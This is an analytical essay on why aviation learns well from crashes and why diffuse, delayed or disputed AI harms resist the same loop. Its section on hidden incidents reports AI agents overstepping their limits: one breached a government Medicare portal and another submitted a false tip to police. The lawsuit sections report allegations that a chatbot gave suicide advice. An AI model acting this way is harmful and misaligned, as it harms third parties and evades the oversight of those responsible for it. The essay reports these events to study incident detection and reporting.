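# Learning from failure in aviation and AI: why it matters that crashes are visible and traceable

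## How aviation learns from accidents, and the argument about AI

Flying on an airline is now one of the safest ways to travel, though it took a century and about 185,000 deaths in civil aircraft to get there. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline below 1 in 98 million. Higgins attributes much of this safety to investigators working out what led to a crash, and manufacturers and airlines then changing their aircraft and procedures to stop it from happening again.

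Whether artificial intelligence (AI) can become safe in the same way is an open question. Higgins thinks AI companies should copy the airlines. This may not work, because many harms people attribute to AI are very different from plane crashes. They are spread thinly across many people, or they appear late, or informed people disagree about whether AI caused them. To judge this objection, one needs to know in some detail how aviation learns from accidents.

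### The learning loop

In the learning loop, people notice a failure, investigate and explain it, apply the fix to all similar systems, and see from later results whether the fix worked. In aviation, the first half of the loop follows the international rules in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

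IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, describes how an accident investigation proceeds. The country where the accident happened must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. It must also open an investigation, or hand the job to another country by agreement. The investigating body must be independent of the aviation authorities, because the regulator approved the aircraft and licensed the airline, and those decisions may be among the causes. Each notified country may send a representative and technical advisers. If the accident draws heightened public attention, investigators should publish the established facts within thirty days. They later circulate a draft of the final report for comment and append any comments they reject. The final report,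 which ends with safety recommendations, should be public within twelve months if possible.

Recommendations are not binding, so the next step depends on regulators. They can issue an airworthiness directive (a legal order to inspect or modify every aircraft of a type), rewrite the rules for new designs, or ground the type. The last step is to divide accidents by flights and see whether the rate falls.

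What sets the loop going is a matter of definition. Under Annex 13, as BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13* gives it, an accident is an occurrence between the time anyone boards an aircraft to fly and the time everyone has left it, which does one of the following:

- kills or seriously injures someone, leaving aside natural causes and self-inflicted injuries;
- causes damage or structural failure that weakens the aircraft and would normally need major repair;
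- leaves the aircraft missing or completely inaccessible.

Newer wording, which SKYbrary's *Accident* reproduces, extends the definition to unmanned aircraft. An incident is any occurrence, other than an accident, that affects or could affect the safety of operation. A serious incident is one whose circumstances show that an accident nearly occurred, and it differs from an accident only in its result. Someone new to the scene can therefore recognise an accident by counting the injured and looking at the airframe, without first establishing what caused it or whether anyone did anything wrong.

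The sole aim of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents, and Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* states that it does not assign blame or liability. Courts can deal with those separately. Investigators' independence is not always secure in practice. According to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*, ICAO decided to tighten the rules after accidents with suspected links to deliberate interference, because of doubts that investigators had been free to finish their work.

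### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet went through the whole loop, after one false start. In May 1952 it became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. To make its jet engines economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall was about 50 per cent greater than usual. Every flight stretched the thin aluminium skin and then let it relax. Repeated loading like this can cause fatigue, in which metal eventually breaks under a much smaller load than it could bear steadily.

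On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up while climbing out of Rome and fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes what followed. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet passenger services. A committee drawn from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness requirements, considered the possible causes and thought fire the most likely. They had no reason to suspect the cabin structure, because de Havilland had put a test section through 18,000 pressure cycles before it cracked, and the Comet's planned life was about 10,000 flights. With no cause established, engineers modified the aircraft to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", as the Board's chairman put it. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen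 days later a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre at Farnborough, took over the investigation. The Royal Navy was already raising the Elba wreck from depths of 130 to 180 metres, using underwater television for the first time in such a search. By the end of August it had recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft by weight. Meanwhile, the RAE submerged the cabin of another Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank and filled the cabin with water. It then pumped more water in and out to simulate repeated flights, and loaded the wings to simulate gusts. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that bursts in a tank can still be examined, whereas one pressurised with air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb.

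G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service, and its cabin split at the corner of a window after 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank. The total of 3,060 seems too high to explain why two other aircraft broke up after 1,290 and 900 flights. For roughly this reason, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer told the court he was not entirely satisfied. The RAE replied that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by a factor of nine or more, and these three differed by a factor of little more than three.

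The wreckage confirmed that fatigue had happened, whereas the tank could show only that it was possible. Marks on the wings matched pieces of the cabin wall, and their pattern made sense only if the wings were still whole when the cabin burst. In July the RAE moved the search back along the flight path, and in August it obtained a piece of cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat had found. The piece had two small windows for radio aerials, and experts identified fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near a corner of the rear window.

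De Havilland's own test section outlasted G-ALYU many times over. The company's engineers had earlier loaded the same section to twice the working pressure to prove the cabin safe. The overload permanently stretched the metal at the most stressed points, which lowered the stress there in every later cycle and made the section tougher than any Comet in service. The court's expert assessors thought this was at least part of the reason it lasted so much longer.

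The court concluded that fatigue of the pressure cabin had destroyed the Elba aircraft. The Naples wreck lay too deep to raise, so the court could say only that the same explanation appeared to fit. Unlike a modern Annex 13 investigation, the court also had to decide whether anyone had been negligent, and it found that no one had.

The minister told Parliament that the government accepted every recommendation (Hansard, 1955). De Havilland undertook to use thicker metal and to redesign the windows and other openings. The Air Registration Board decided to require two airframes of each new type for testing, one for steady loads and one for fatigue. A July 1956 rule directly addressed de Havilland's mistake by requiring fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from the FAA, the US regulator.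 The FAA found no airworthiness directive for the Comet; the compulsory step was the grounding, and the Comet I never returned to its former role. An improved Comet 4 entered service four years later, but by then the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 dominated the market, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*.

Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) list the Comet among the milestones from which the industry learned that airframes have a limited fatigue life. Fatigue accidents still happened afterwards, and the FAA's examples include an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage in 1988. The number of Comet losses in the series is also a little uncertain. Another Comet had broken up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta in 1953. An Indian court attributed that loss to the storm, and the British court saw no sufficient reason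 to disagree, but the FAA treats all three losses as one series.

### Were the windows square?

The popular explanation that the Comets crashed because they had square windows is partly right, since the shape of the windows did matter. Plane & Pilot's *The Mystery* attributes the crashes to fatigue that a "squarish" window design made worse, and the FAA also emphasizes the shape. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a test of another Comet I fuselage over 11,319 pressure cycles. Its cabin windows were rectangles, 16.6 inches by 14, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches. Stress at the corners of the openings was two to three times the level elsewhere in the fuselage, and about 20 per cent higher at the windows than at the escape hatches, which had gentler corners.

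The Elba fracture probably began at an aerial window in the roof, not a passenger window. In the fuselage that Atkinson and colleagues tested, every crack started at a rivet hole near a corner, not at the edge of the opening. No cracks appeared around that fuselage's aerial windows, so the weakest spot was not the same on every Comet. The court found that the fundamental cause was stress around the corners of "windows and other cut-outs" that was too high for a long life, with details such as bolt holes raising it further. The later Comet 2 had rounded windows, and in tests its cracks also began at rivet holes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

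This matters because a designer who learned only to "avoid square windows" could have kept the thin skin and the highly stressed rivet holes, and built another cabin with a short life.

### The argument about AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers train it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until the outputs fit vast amounts of text and other data, then train it further on how to respond. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on such a model, that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step direction.

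Some people who study aviation safety want AI to adopt its methods. Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, argues that people investigating AI failures should work like air crash investigators, known informally as "tin kickers", who look for causes throughout a system and don't assign blame. Higgins would like every AI product to have a button for reporting unsafe answers, and would like AI to have a counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of industry, labour and government bodies that has pooled US safety data since 1997.

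The sceptical view starts from what would have to be true for this to work. Parts of it appear in several writers' work, but the version here is a reconstruction.

1. People must recognise an event as a failure.
2. They must count failures against exposure, that is, against how often harm had the chance to occur.
3. They must trace failures to causes that someone can change.
4. The lesson must still apply to the systems that come next.
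5. Airline crashes largely meet these conditions, and many AI harms do not.

Therefore experience alone will not make AI safe in the way it made flying safe.

The Comet shows why each condition is there. Anyone could see that an airliner in pieces on the seabed was a failure, whereas someone who acts on a subtly wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. The number of crashes has to be compared with the hours flown, and two was a lot for the roughly 25,000 hours Comets had flown by then. Engineers modified the aircraft after the Elba crash without knowing its cause, and the changes did not prevent the crash at Naples. Lessons about pressurised aluminium cabins remained useful because the next jets had them too. John Downer, a scholar of technological risk, attributes much of airliners' reliability to how little their designs change from one version to the next.

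The words "alone" and "many" limit the argument. "Alone" allows for other ways of learning, and aviation no longer learns only from crashes. Higgins describes analysts who search flight-recorder data from routine flights for signs of trouble. "Many" is needed because some AI failures are as obvious as a crash. Macrae points out that US investigators have already examined fatal collisions involving self-driving and partly automated cars.

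The real disagreement, I think it fair to say on the sceptics' behalf, is over why crashes are so easy to learn from.

 

Aviation learns from accidents partly because of its institutions. Governments require accidents to be reported, protect the wreckage and pay for independent investigators, and they could set up something similar for AI. If institutions are the main reason, Higgins and Macrae have the remedy. But aviation also learns because crashes are easy to see and trace, and institutions help less when the harm is hard to notice. Users can report an AI's answer only if it looks wrong to them. Macrae's first example of an AI failure is a biased diagnostic system that worsens care for many patients, and such a failure leaves no crash site to investigate.

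## Visible failures and harms that are diffuse, delayed or disputed

An airliner crash is easy to notice because it happens suddenly and in one place, it has almost no background rate (the rate at which a harm would occur without the technology), and nobody disputes that it is bad. People didn't need statistics to see that something had gone wrong with the Comet, for example.

A harm is diffuse when it is spread over so many people or events that no single case stands out. Suppose a billing program overcharges a million customers by five cents each. The loss is immediate and nobody would defend it, but few customers will notice.

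A delayed harm appears long after someone used the system that contributed to it. A company might use AI-written code with a security flaw that thieves discover two years later. The theft that follows is a single event and plainly harmful, but by then the company's staff may not remember which tool wrote the code.

A harm is disputed when informed people disagree about whether it is a harm or whether the system caused it. If someone dies an hour after a long conversation with a chatbot, the death is neither diffuse nor delayed, but the family and the company may disagree completely about its cause.

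Many harms combine these features. Macrae's biased diagnostic system does diffuse harm, and if it misses slow-growing cancers the harm is delayed as well.

Public records of AI failures over-represent failures that resemble crashes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that databases built from news reports contain too many acute, dramatic events and too few chronic, diffuse ones. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the companies that provide or deploy an AI system may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, and then depend entirely on reports from the people harmed. Those people must first notice the harm, and it is unclear what they should report, because nobody has settled whether harm that one model does to many people is one incident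 or many.

### The arithmetic of background rates

Suppose that B cases of some harm would happen in a year on average anyway, and a new technology adds A more. Someone who counts cases sees only the total, which varies by chance from year to year even if nothing about the world changes. If cases occur independently, the yearly count without the technology roughly follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far counts typically stray from the average) of √B. That count would fall within two standard deviations of B about 95 times in 100, so a simple count reveals the technology's contribution only when A exceeds roughly 2√B.

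For airliner crashes, B is close to zero, and one crash is enough. The square-root rule is an approximation that is less accurate for small numbers, but an exact Poisson calculation supports the same conclusion here. If the expected number of cases is 0.01, the chance of seeing at least one is about 1 per cent.

Suicide is very different. The United States recorded 48,824 suicides in 2024, according to *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury*, a statistics page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The square root of that is about 221, so roughly twice that number, or 440 extra deaths, could be indistinguishable from chance variation. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that B is known. An analyst who takes B from the previous year's count has to allow for chance in both years, which raises the threshold to about 625. Suicides also sometimes cluster, which makes the count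 more variable than the formula implies.

Real changes in the suicide rate hide far more than chance does. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) lists official counts of 45,979 suicides in 2020, 48,183 in 2021 and 49,476 in 2022. The increase from 2020 to 2021 alone was about three and a half times the threshold for comparing two years' counts. Even so, the paper reports no statistically significant trend in the age-adjusted rate between 2018 and 2023.

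Experts also do not know why the count then fell. *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, lists the new 988 crisis line, wider benefits and time since the pandemic as possible factors. HealthDay (2025) reported that Katherine Keyes, a public health professor at Columbia University, thought it was unclear whether the 2024 decline was more than "a blip on the radar".

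Whether suicide deaths rose or fell in 2025 depends on which provisional count is used. In July 2026, *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gave a count of 48,789 for 2025, 35 fewer than in 2024. By September, later provisional data put the 2025 total nearly 250 above the 2024 total, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026).

Looking at a narrower group can help if the harm is concentrated in that group. The table applies the same rule to several US death counts from the CDC.

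| Deaths | Count, used as B | 2√B | 2√B as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all ages, 2024 | 683,491 | 1,653 | 0.2% |
| Suicide, all ages, 2024 | 48,824 | 442 | 0.9% |
| Suicide, ages 15–24, 2023 | 5,936 | 154 | 2.6% |
| Suicide, ages 10–14, 2023 | 481 | 44 | 9.1% |

Among children aged 10 to 14, random variation could mask only about 44 extra deaths, a tenth of the number it could mask in the whole population. But those 44 would be a 9 per cent rise. In a smaller group, the technology has to raise the risk by a larger proportion before the extra deaths stand out.

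### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Two drug disasters show how much a harm's background rate matters. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it, often for morning sickness. If a woman took it within a certain period of a few weeks early in pregnancy, it could stop her baby's limbs from forming properly. Some children were born with hands or feet growing almost directly from the trunk, a condition so rare that most doctors had never seen a case.

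In late 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently suspected that thalidomide was causing birth defects. McBride wrote in a letter to *The Lancet* that December that severe abnormalities normally occurred in about 1.5 per cent of babies, but in almost 20 per cent of those whose mothers had taken the drug. Its manufacturer, Grünenthal, had already withdrawn it in Germany in November. Estimates of the number of children harmed worldwide are usually around 10,000, although nobody could count the miscarriages.

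Although thalidomide caused a distinctive injury in babies, it was on sale for four years before the link was discovered. Mothers took the pills months before giving birth, and a doctor who saw one affected baby had little reason to suspect an epidemic. But once someone put a handful of cases together, they hardly needed statistics to recognize the pattern.

The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck began selling in the United States in May 1999, probably harmed many more people, and the evidence was much harder to interpret. It raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis, so a cardiologist would not have found it unusual for a patient taking Vioxx to have one.

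The first strong hint came from a trial that compared Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Bombardier and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 that 0.4 per cent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out.

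A later trial, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, randomly assigned 2,586 people to the drug or a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues reported in the same journal in 2005 that 46 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck had withdrawn the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its launch.

The number of people Vioxx harmed is still uncertain. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Much of that range reflects uncertainty about B, the background rate, which ran from 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year in the studies they used. In an earlier analysis, which compared Vioxx with a rival drug and stopped at 2003, Graham had estimated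 about 28,000. Merck disputed such figures, and it did not concede that Vioxx had caused the plaintiffs' injuries when it agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

Graham's later estimate implies 16,000 to 26,000 extra cases a year. Against a background count, B, of roughly a million heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, chance variation (2√B) is only about 2,000, so if the estimate is right, chance did not hide the harm. The harm was hard to see because nobody knew B to within 20,000. Treatment was improving, and in 2000 cardiologists redefined a heart attack around a more sensitive blood test. Heart disease deaths still shift by thousands without any single obvious cause. Ahmad and colleagues report 11,217 more in 2025 than in 2024, even though the overall death rate fell. That increase is almost five times what chance variation in the two counts would explain.

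The placebo trial succeeded with a tiny fraction of the patients because the researchers could measure B in the placebo group instead of having to know it in advance.

A similar trial of chatbots and suicide would have to be enormous. If it followed 100,000 people in each group for a year, about 14 suicides would be expected in each at the current US rate of 14.4 per 100,000, and the trial could barely detect a doubling of the risk. To detect a 10 per cent increase, it would need nearly six million people in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for such comparisons. It had more than 900 million a week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). But someone would have to link accounts to death records, and the groups being compared would have to differ only in their exposure to the chatbot.

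### Deaths after long chatbot conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his family sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot advised him on how to end his life (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They also allege that it offered to help him write a note.

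OpenAI replied in a court filing in November that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company argued that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that by his own account people he turned to had ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else.

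OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts, and in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) it objects that the family's lawsuit quoted "selective portions" that need more context. Both sides can read the same messages and still disagree about what would have happened without them.

OpenAI's points do not settle that question. A person already at high risk may be especially vulnerable to a bad reply, and a hundred good replies do not cancel the effect of a harmful one. But a harmful reply before a death does not prove that the person would otherwise have lived. When engineers doubted the Comet's cabin, they could test another Comet in a tank. Investigators can rerun a chatbot from a stored conversation, but that does not show what the person would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

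The earlier cases against Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personas, ended in settlements, so no jury decided whether its chatbots had caused the alleged harm. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide. The company's main early defence was that the law protects a chatbot's words as free speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. Clare Duffy reported for CNN in January 2026 that Character.AI and Google, its co-defendant, had agreed to settle this and other families' suits.

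The suits against OpenAI have multiplied. A California court has combined many of them into one proceeding, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 in December. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophical mentor and romanticised death. His father had thought he was "totally safe" using it. OpenAI says generally that such cases involve "many factors and circumstances" that the first filings often leave out.

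In October, eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of various illegal practices (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

One of the main legal questions is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability. The answer matters a great deal for who pays, but it will not show how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

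National statistics will not show whether chatbots cause suicides either. Chance variation alone could hide about 440 deaths in a year. Even if all 33 suits concerned deaths in the United States in a single year, and every allegation were true, they would amount to less than a tenth of that number. US suicides fell in both 2023 and 2024 while chatbot use grew quickly. For the same reason, that fall is compatible with chatbots causing hundreds of deaths or preventing hundreds. Estimates of how many conversations about suicide go wrong each year run into the millions, but they count bad replies rather than deaths.

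So far, the lawsuits have prompted more change than the statistics. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress, without conceding that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. Engineers also modified the Comet before they knew why it had crashed. A second crash soon showed that those changes had not worked, but the suicide count is unlikely to show it if the parental controls fail.

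### The missing white-collar jobs

Harm to employment is diffuse, delayed and disputed. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Axios, in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers point to AI as a possible cause.

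They also found that the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, which makes it especially hard to see. A worker who loses a job to software knows the date and the employer, and may know the reason. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and hears nothing can't tell whether the cause was AI, a cautious finance department or a stronger applicant, and the employer may not be sure either.

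A shortfall of 1.5 million is far too large to be due to chance. AI's share of it is unsettled because it depends on B, the number of white-collar jobs there would have been without AI. The estimate calculates B by extending the pre-pandemic trend, but several things other than AI could have pushed employment below that trend. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Firms that had learned to manage remote staff could more easily hire abroad.

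The timing also gives some reason for doubt, because the decline dates from April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had reorganised their work around it. AI could still account for a growing share of the gap since then, particularly now that AI agents can finish software tasks that used to take a skilled person a day. It would help to know whether hiring fell most in the occupations where AI is most useful, and whether it fell after employers adopted AI. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because AI is good at programming and companies had also hired too many programmers.

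People also disagree about how harmful it is if AI makes first jobs harder to find. To someone who can't find one, the harm is clear. An economist may reply that the overall economy is still adding jobs, and that earlier technologies also removed some kinds of work while creating others. Investigators can start work on a plane crash without first settling whether it was harmful.

### Aviation's own disputed harm

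Aviation has not done well with this sort of problem either. Most jet airliners take their cabin air from the engines, and oil fumes sometimes leak into it. Some pilots and cabin crew believe these fumes have made them chronically ill. Their symptoms, such as tiredness and difficulty concentrating, are common among people who rarely fly, so a doctor can't recognise the illness from the symptoms alone. In 2013 the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government, thought a toxic cause unlikely. Many crew members who report being ill do not accept this, and the argument has gone on for decades.

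Aviation worked out why the Comet broke up, and it has the same regulators, airlines and manufacturers available for this question. This isn't a perfectly fair test of them, since Annex 13 investigators deal with accidents, not chronic illness. Still, it counts in favour of the sceptics' view that crashes are easy to learn from mainly because of what crashes are like.

### Single events that stayed hidden

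Some recent AI failures were single events with a definite time and place, but people who should have known about them did not.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

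In July, a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the episode in October in a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

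Neither harm was diffuse. The false tip was one message, sent on one day, and nobody defended it. But tip lines receive plenty of junk, so the police had no reason to single out this message, and they could not have guessed that an AI model had sent it. Anyone nearby can see that an airliner has crashed, whereas an agent's actions on a website may look much like any other visitor's. Often only the company that runs the agent has a record linking those actions to it, and the company may not have checked. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

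Institutions could do much more about this problem than about missing jobs. A company can search its agents' logs, and a law can require it to tell a website's owner what it finds within days. Existing rules are narrow. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither the Medicare breach nor the Philadelphia tip appears to qualify. By contrast, aviation's definition of a serious incident covers an airliner that nearly crashes, even if no one on board is hurt.

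## Counting failures and measuring exposure

Even if AI companies promptly reported every breached portal and false tip, the total would not show whether AI agents were becoming safer. Incidents could double because the agents got worse or because the same agents did twice as much work. To tell which, someone has to divide the number of incidents by exposure, meaning the amount of work the agents did.

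Accident counts can mislead when some airlines fly much more than others. In 2025 carriers based in North America had 16 accidents and carriers based in Africa had seven, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association. But African carriers fly so much less that their rate was 7.86 accidents per million flights, against 1.68 for North American carriers. Worldwide, IATA counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 accidents per million.

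Flights make a better denominator here than miles or hours. A ten-hour flight has one take-off and one landing, just like a one-hour flight, and much of the danger is near the ground. Of the 101 airliner accidents in Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), only 30 happened en route.

### What eight crashes can show

Eight is a small number to draw conclusions from. If fatal accidents occur independently, a count of eight is compatible with any long-run average between about 3.5 and 15.8 a year (the 95 per cent confidence interval), or between one fatal accident in 11 million flights and one in 2.5 million. If the average were 3.5, a year with eight or more would occur about once in 40 years, and if it were 15.8, a year with eight or fewer would be equally rare. IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 2024, so the rise to eight is no evidence that flying became more dangerous.

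ICAO's figures vary even more from year to year. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024) lists 2023 as the safest year of the previous five, with one fatal accident after seven in 2022. ICAO then counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025. Chance variation around a constant average of about five a year could easily produce a sequence like this.

Longer periods are more informative. IATA reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The later figure corresponds to about 31 fatal accidents. If airlines flew about as much in the earlier period, there were about 49 then, and the difference of 18 is about two standard deviations. The fatal accident rate fell by more than a third, and it took two five-year periods of worldwide data to distinguish that improvement from chance.

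### Three counts of the same year

For 2024, IATA counted 54 accidents and ICAO counted 95. Both leave out small aircraft, but they define an accident differently. ICAO applies the Annex 13 definition, under which a passenger's broken leg in turbulence makes the flight an accident. IATA requires a death or major structural damage that costs more than $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's value to repair, whichever is lower. It leaves out turbulence injuries if the aircraft has little or no damage.

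Turbulence probably accounts for most of the difference. It caused 24 of ICAO's 66 accidents in 2023, and the Flight Safety Foundation, which counts accidents in a third way, lists 35 turbulence accidents for 2024. IATA also counts charter flights, which narrows the difference because ICAO's headline figures cover only scheduled ones.

| Who counted | Accidents in 2024 (fatal) | Accidents in 2025 (fatal) |
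|---|---|---|
| IATA | 54 (7) | 51 (8) |
| ICAO | 95 (10) | 85 (4) |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 140 (15) | 101 (12) |

All three report fewer accidents in 2025, but fatal accidents fell by more than half on ICAO's count and rose slightly on IATA's. One reason may be that they count different flights. An Air India crash killed 260 people, a collision near Washington killed 67, a turboprop that flew into the ground in the former Soviet Union killed 48, and a crash off Honduras killed 12. Those deaths add up to 387, exactly ICAO's total for the year. ICAO's total therefore seems to leave out the crash of a UPS cargo jet in Louisville that killed 15 people, presumably because ICAO did not class it as a scheduled flight.

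Neither organisation has made a mistake. A cabin crew union concerned about broken bones needs ICAO's count, while an aircraft insurer may prefer IATA's. But anyone who compared IATA's 54 for one year with ICAO's 85 for the next would mistake a difference in counting for a sharp decline in safety.

An unchanged definition can still come to cover different events over time. IATA has not adjusted its $1 million damage threshold for inflation since 2005, so progressively milder damage now qualifies as an accident. IATA discloses this in its notes, and ICAO's yearly report lists each accident it counted, so an outsider can work out where the two organizations' totals differ.

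### Where AI incident counts come from

Two of the best-known public counts of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

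The AI Incident Database has less than a sixth as many incidents as the OECD monitor, even though its definition is broader. It accepts any alleged harm or near harm implicating an AI system, whereas the OECD keeps potential harms on a separate list. The difference in size comes from how the two get their material. People send reports to the AI Incident Database, usually after reading a news article, and editors check them. Just 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service and uses a language model to sort them. It processes news in four-day windows, so an article about a lawsuit that appears a month after the event can enter as a new incident. Stories about general trends get in as well.

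An incident count can depend more on the choice of source than on what happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, including 1,143 from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Removing duplicates may have lowered the smaller figure, but a researcher who used only one of these two sources would still have had a very different impression of the problem depending on which one it was.

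Even a complete list of news stories would often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes this problem in public databases. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and they can't see a company's logs.

### What companies must report

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps, but few are in force. The table shows the position in December 2026.

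| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
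| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

Under Article 73, a serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The fundamental rights category is unusual because it could include cases without injury or physical damage, such as a recruitment system that illegally rejects older applicants.

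That duty covers high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the obligations for these systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before those dates.

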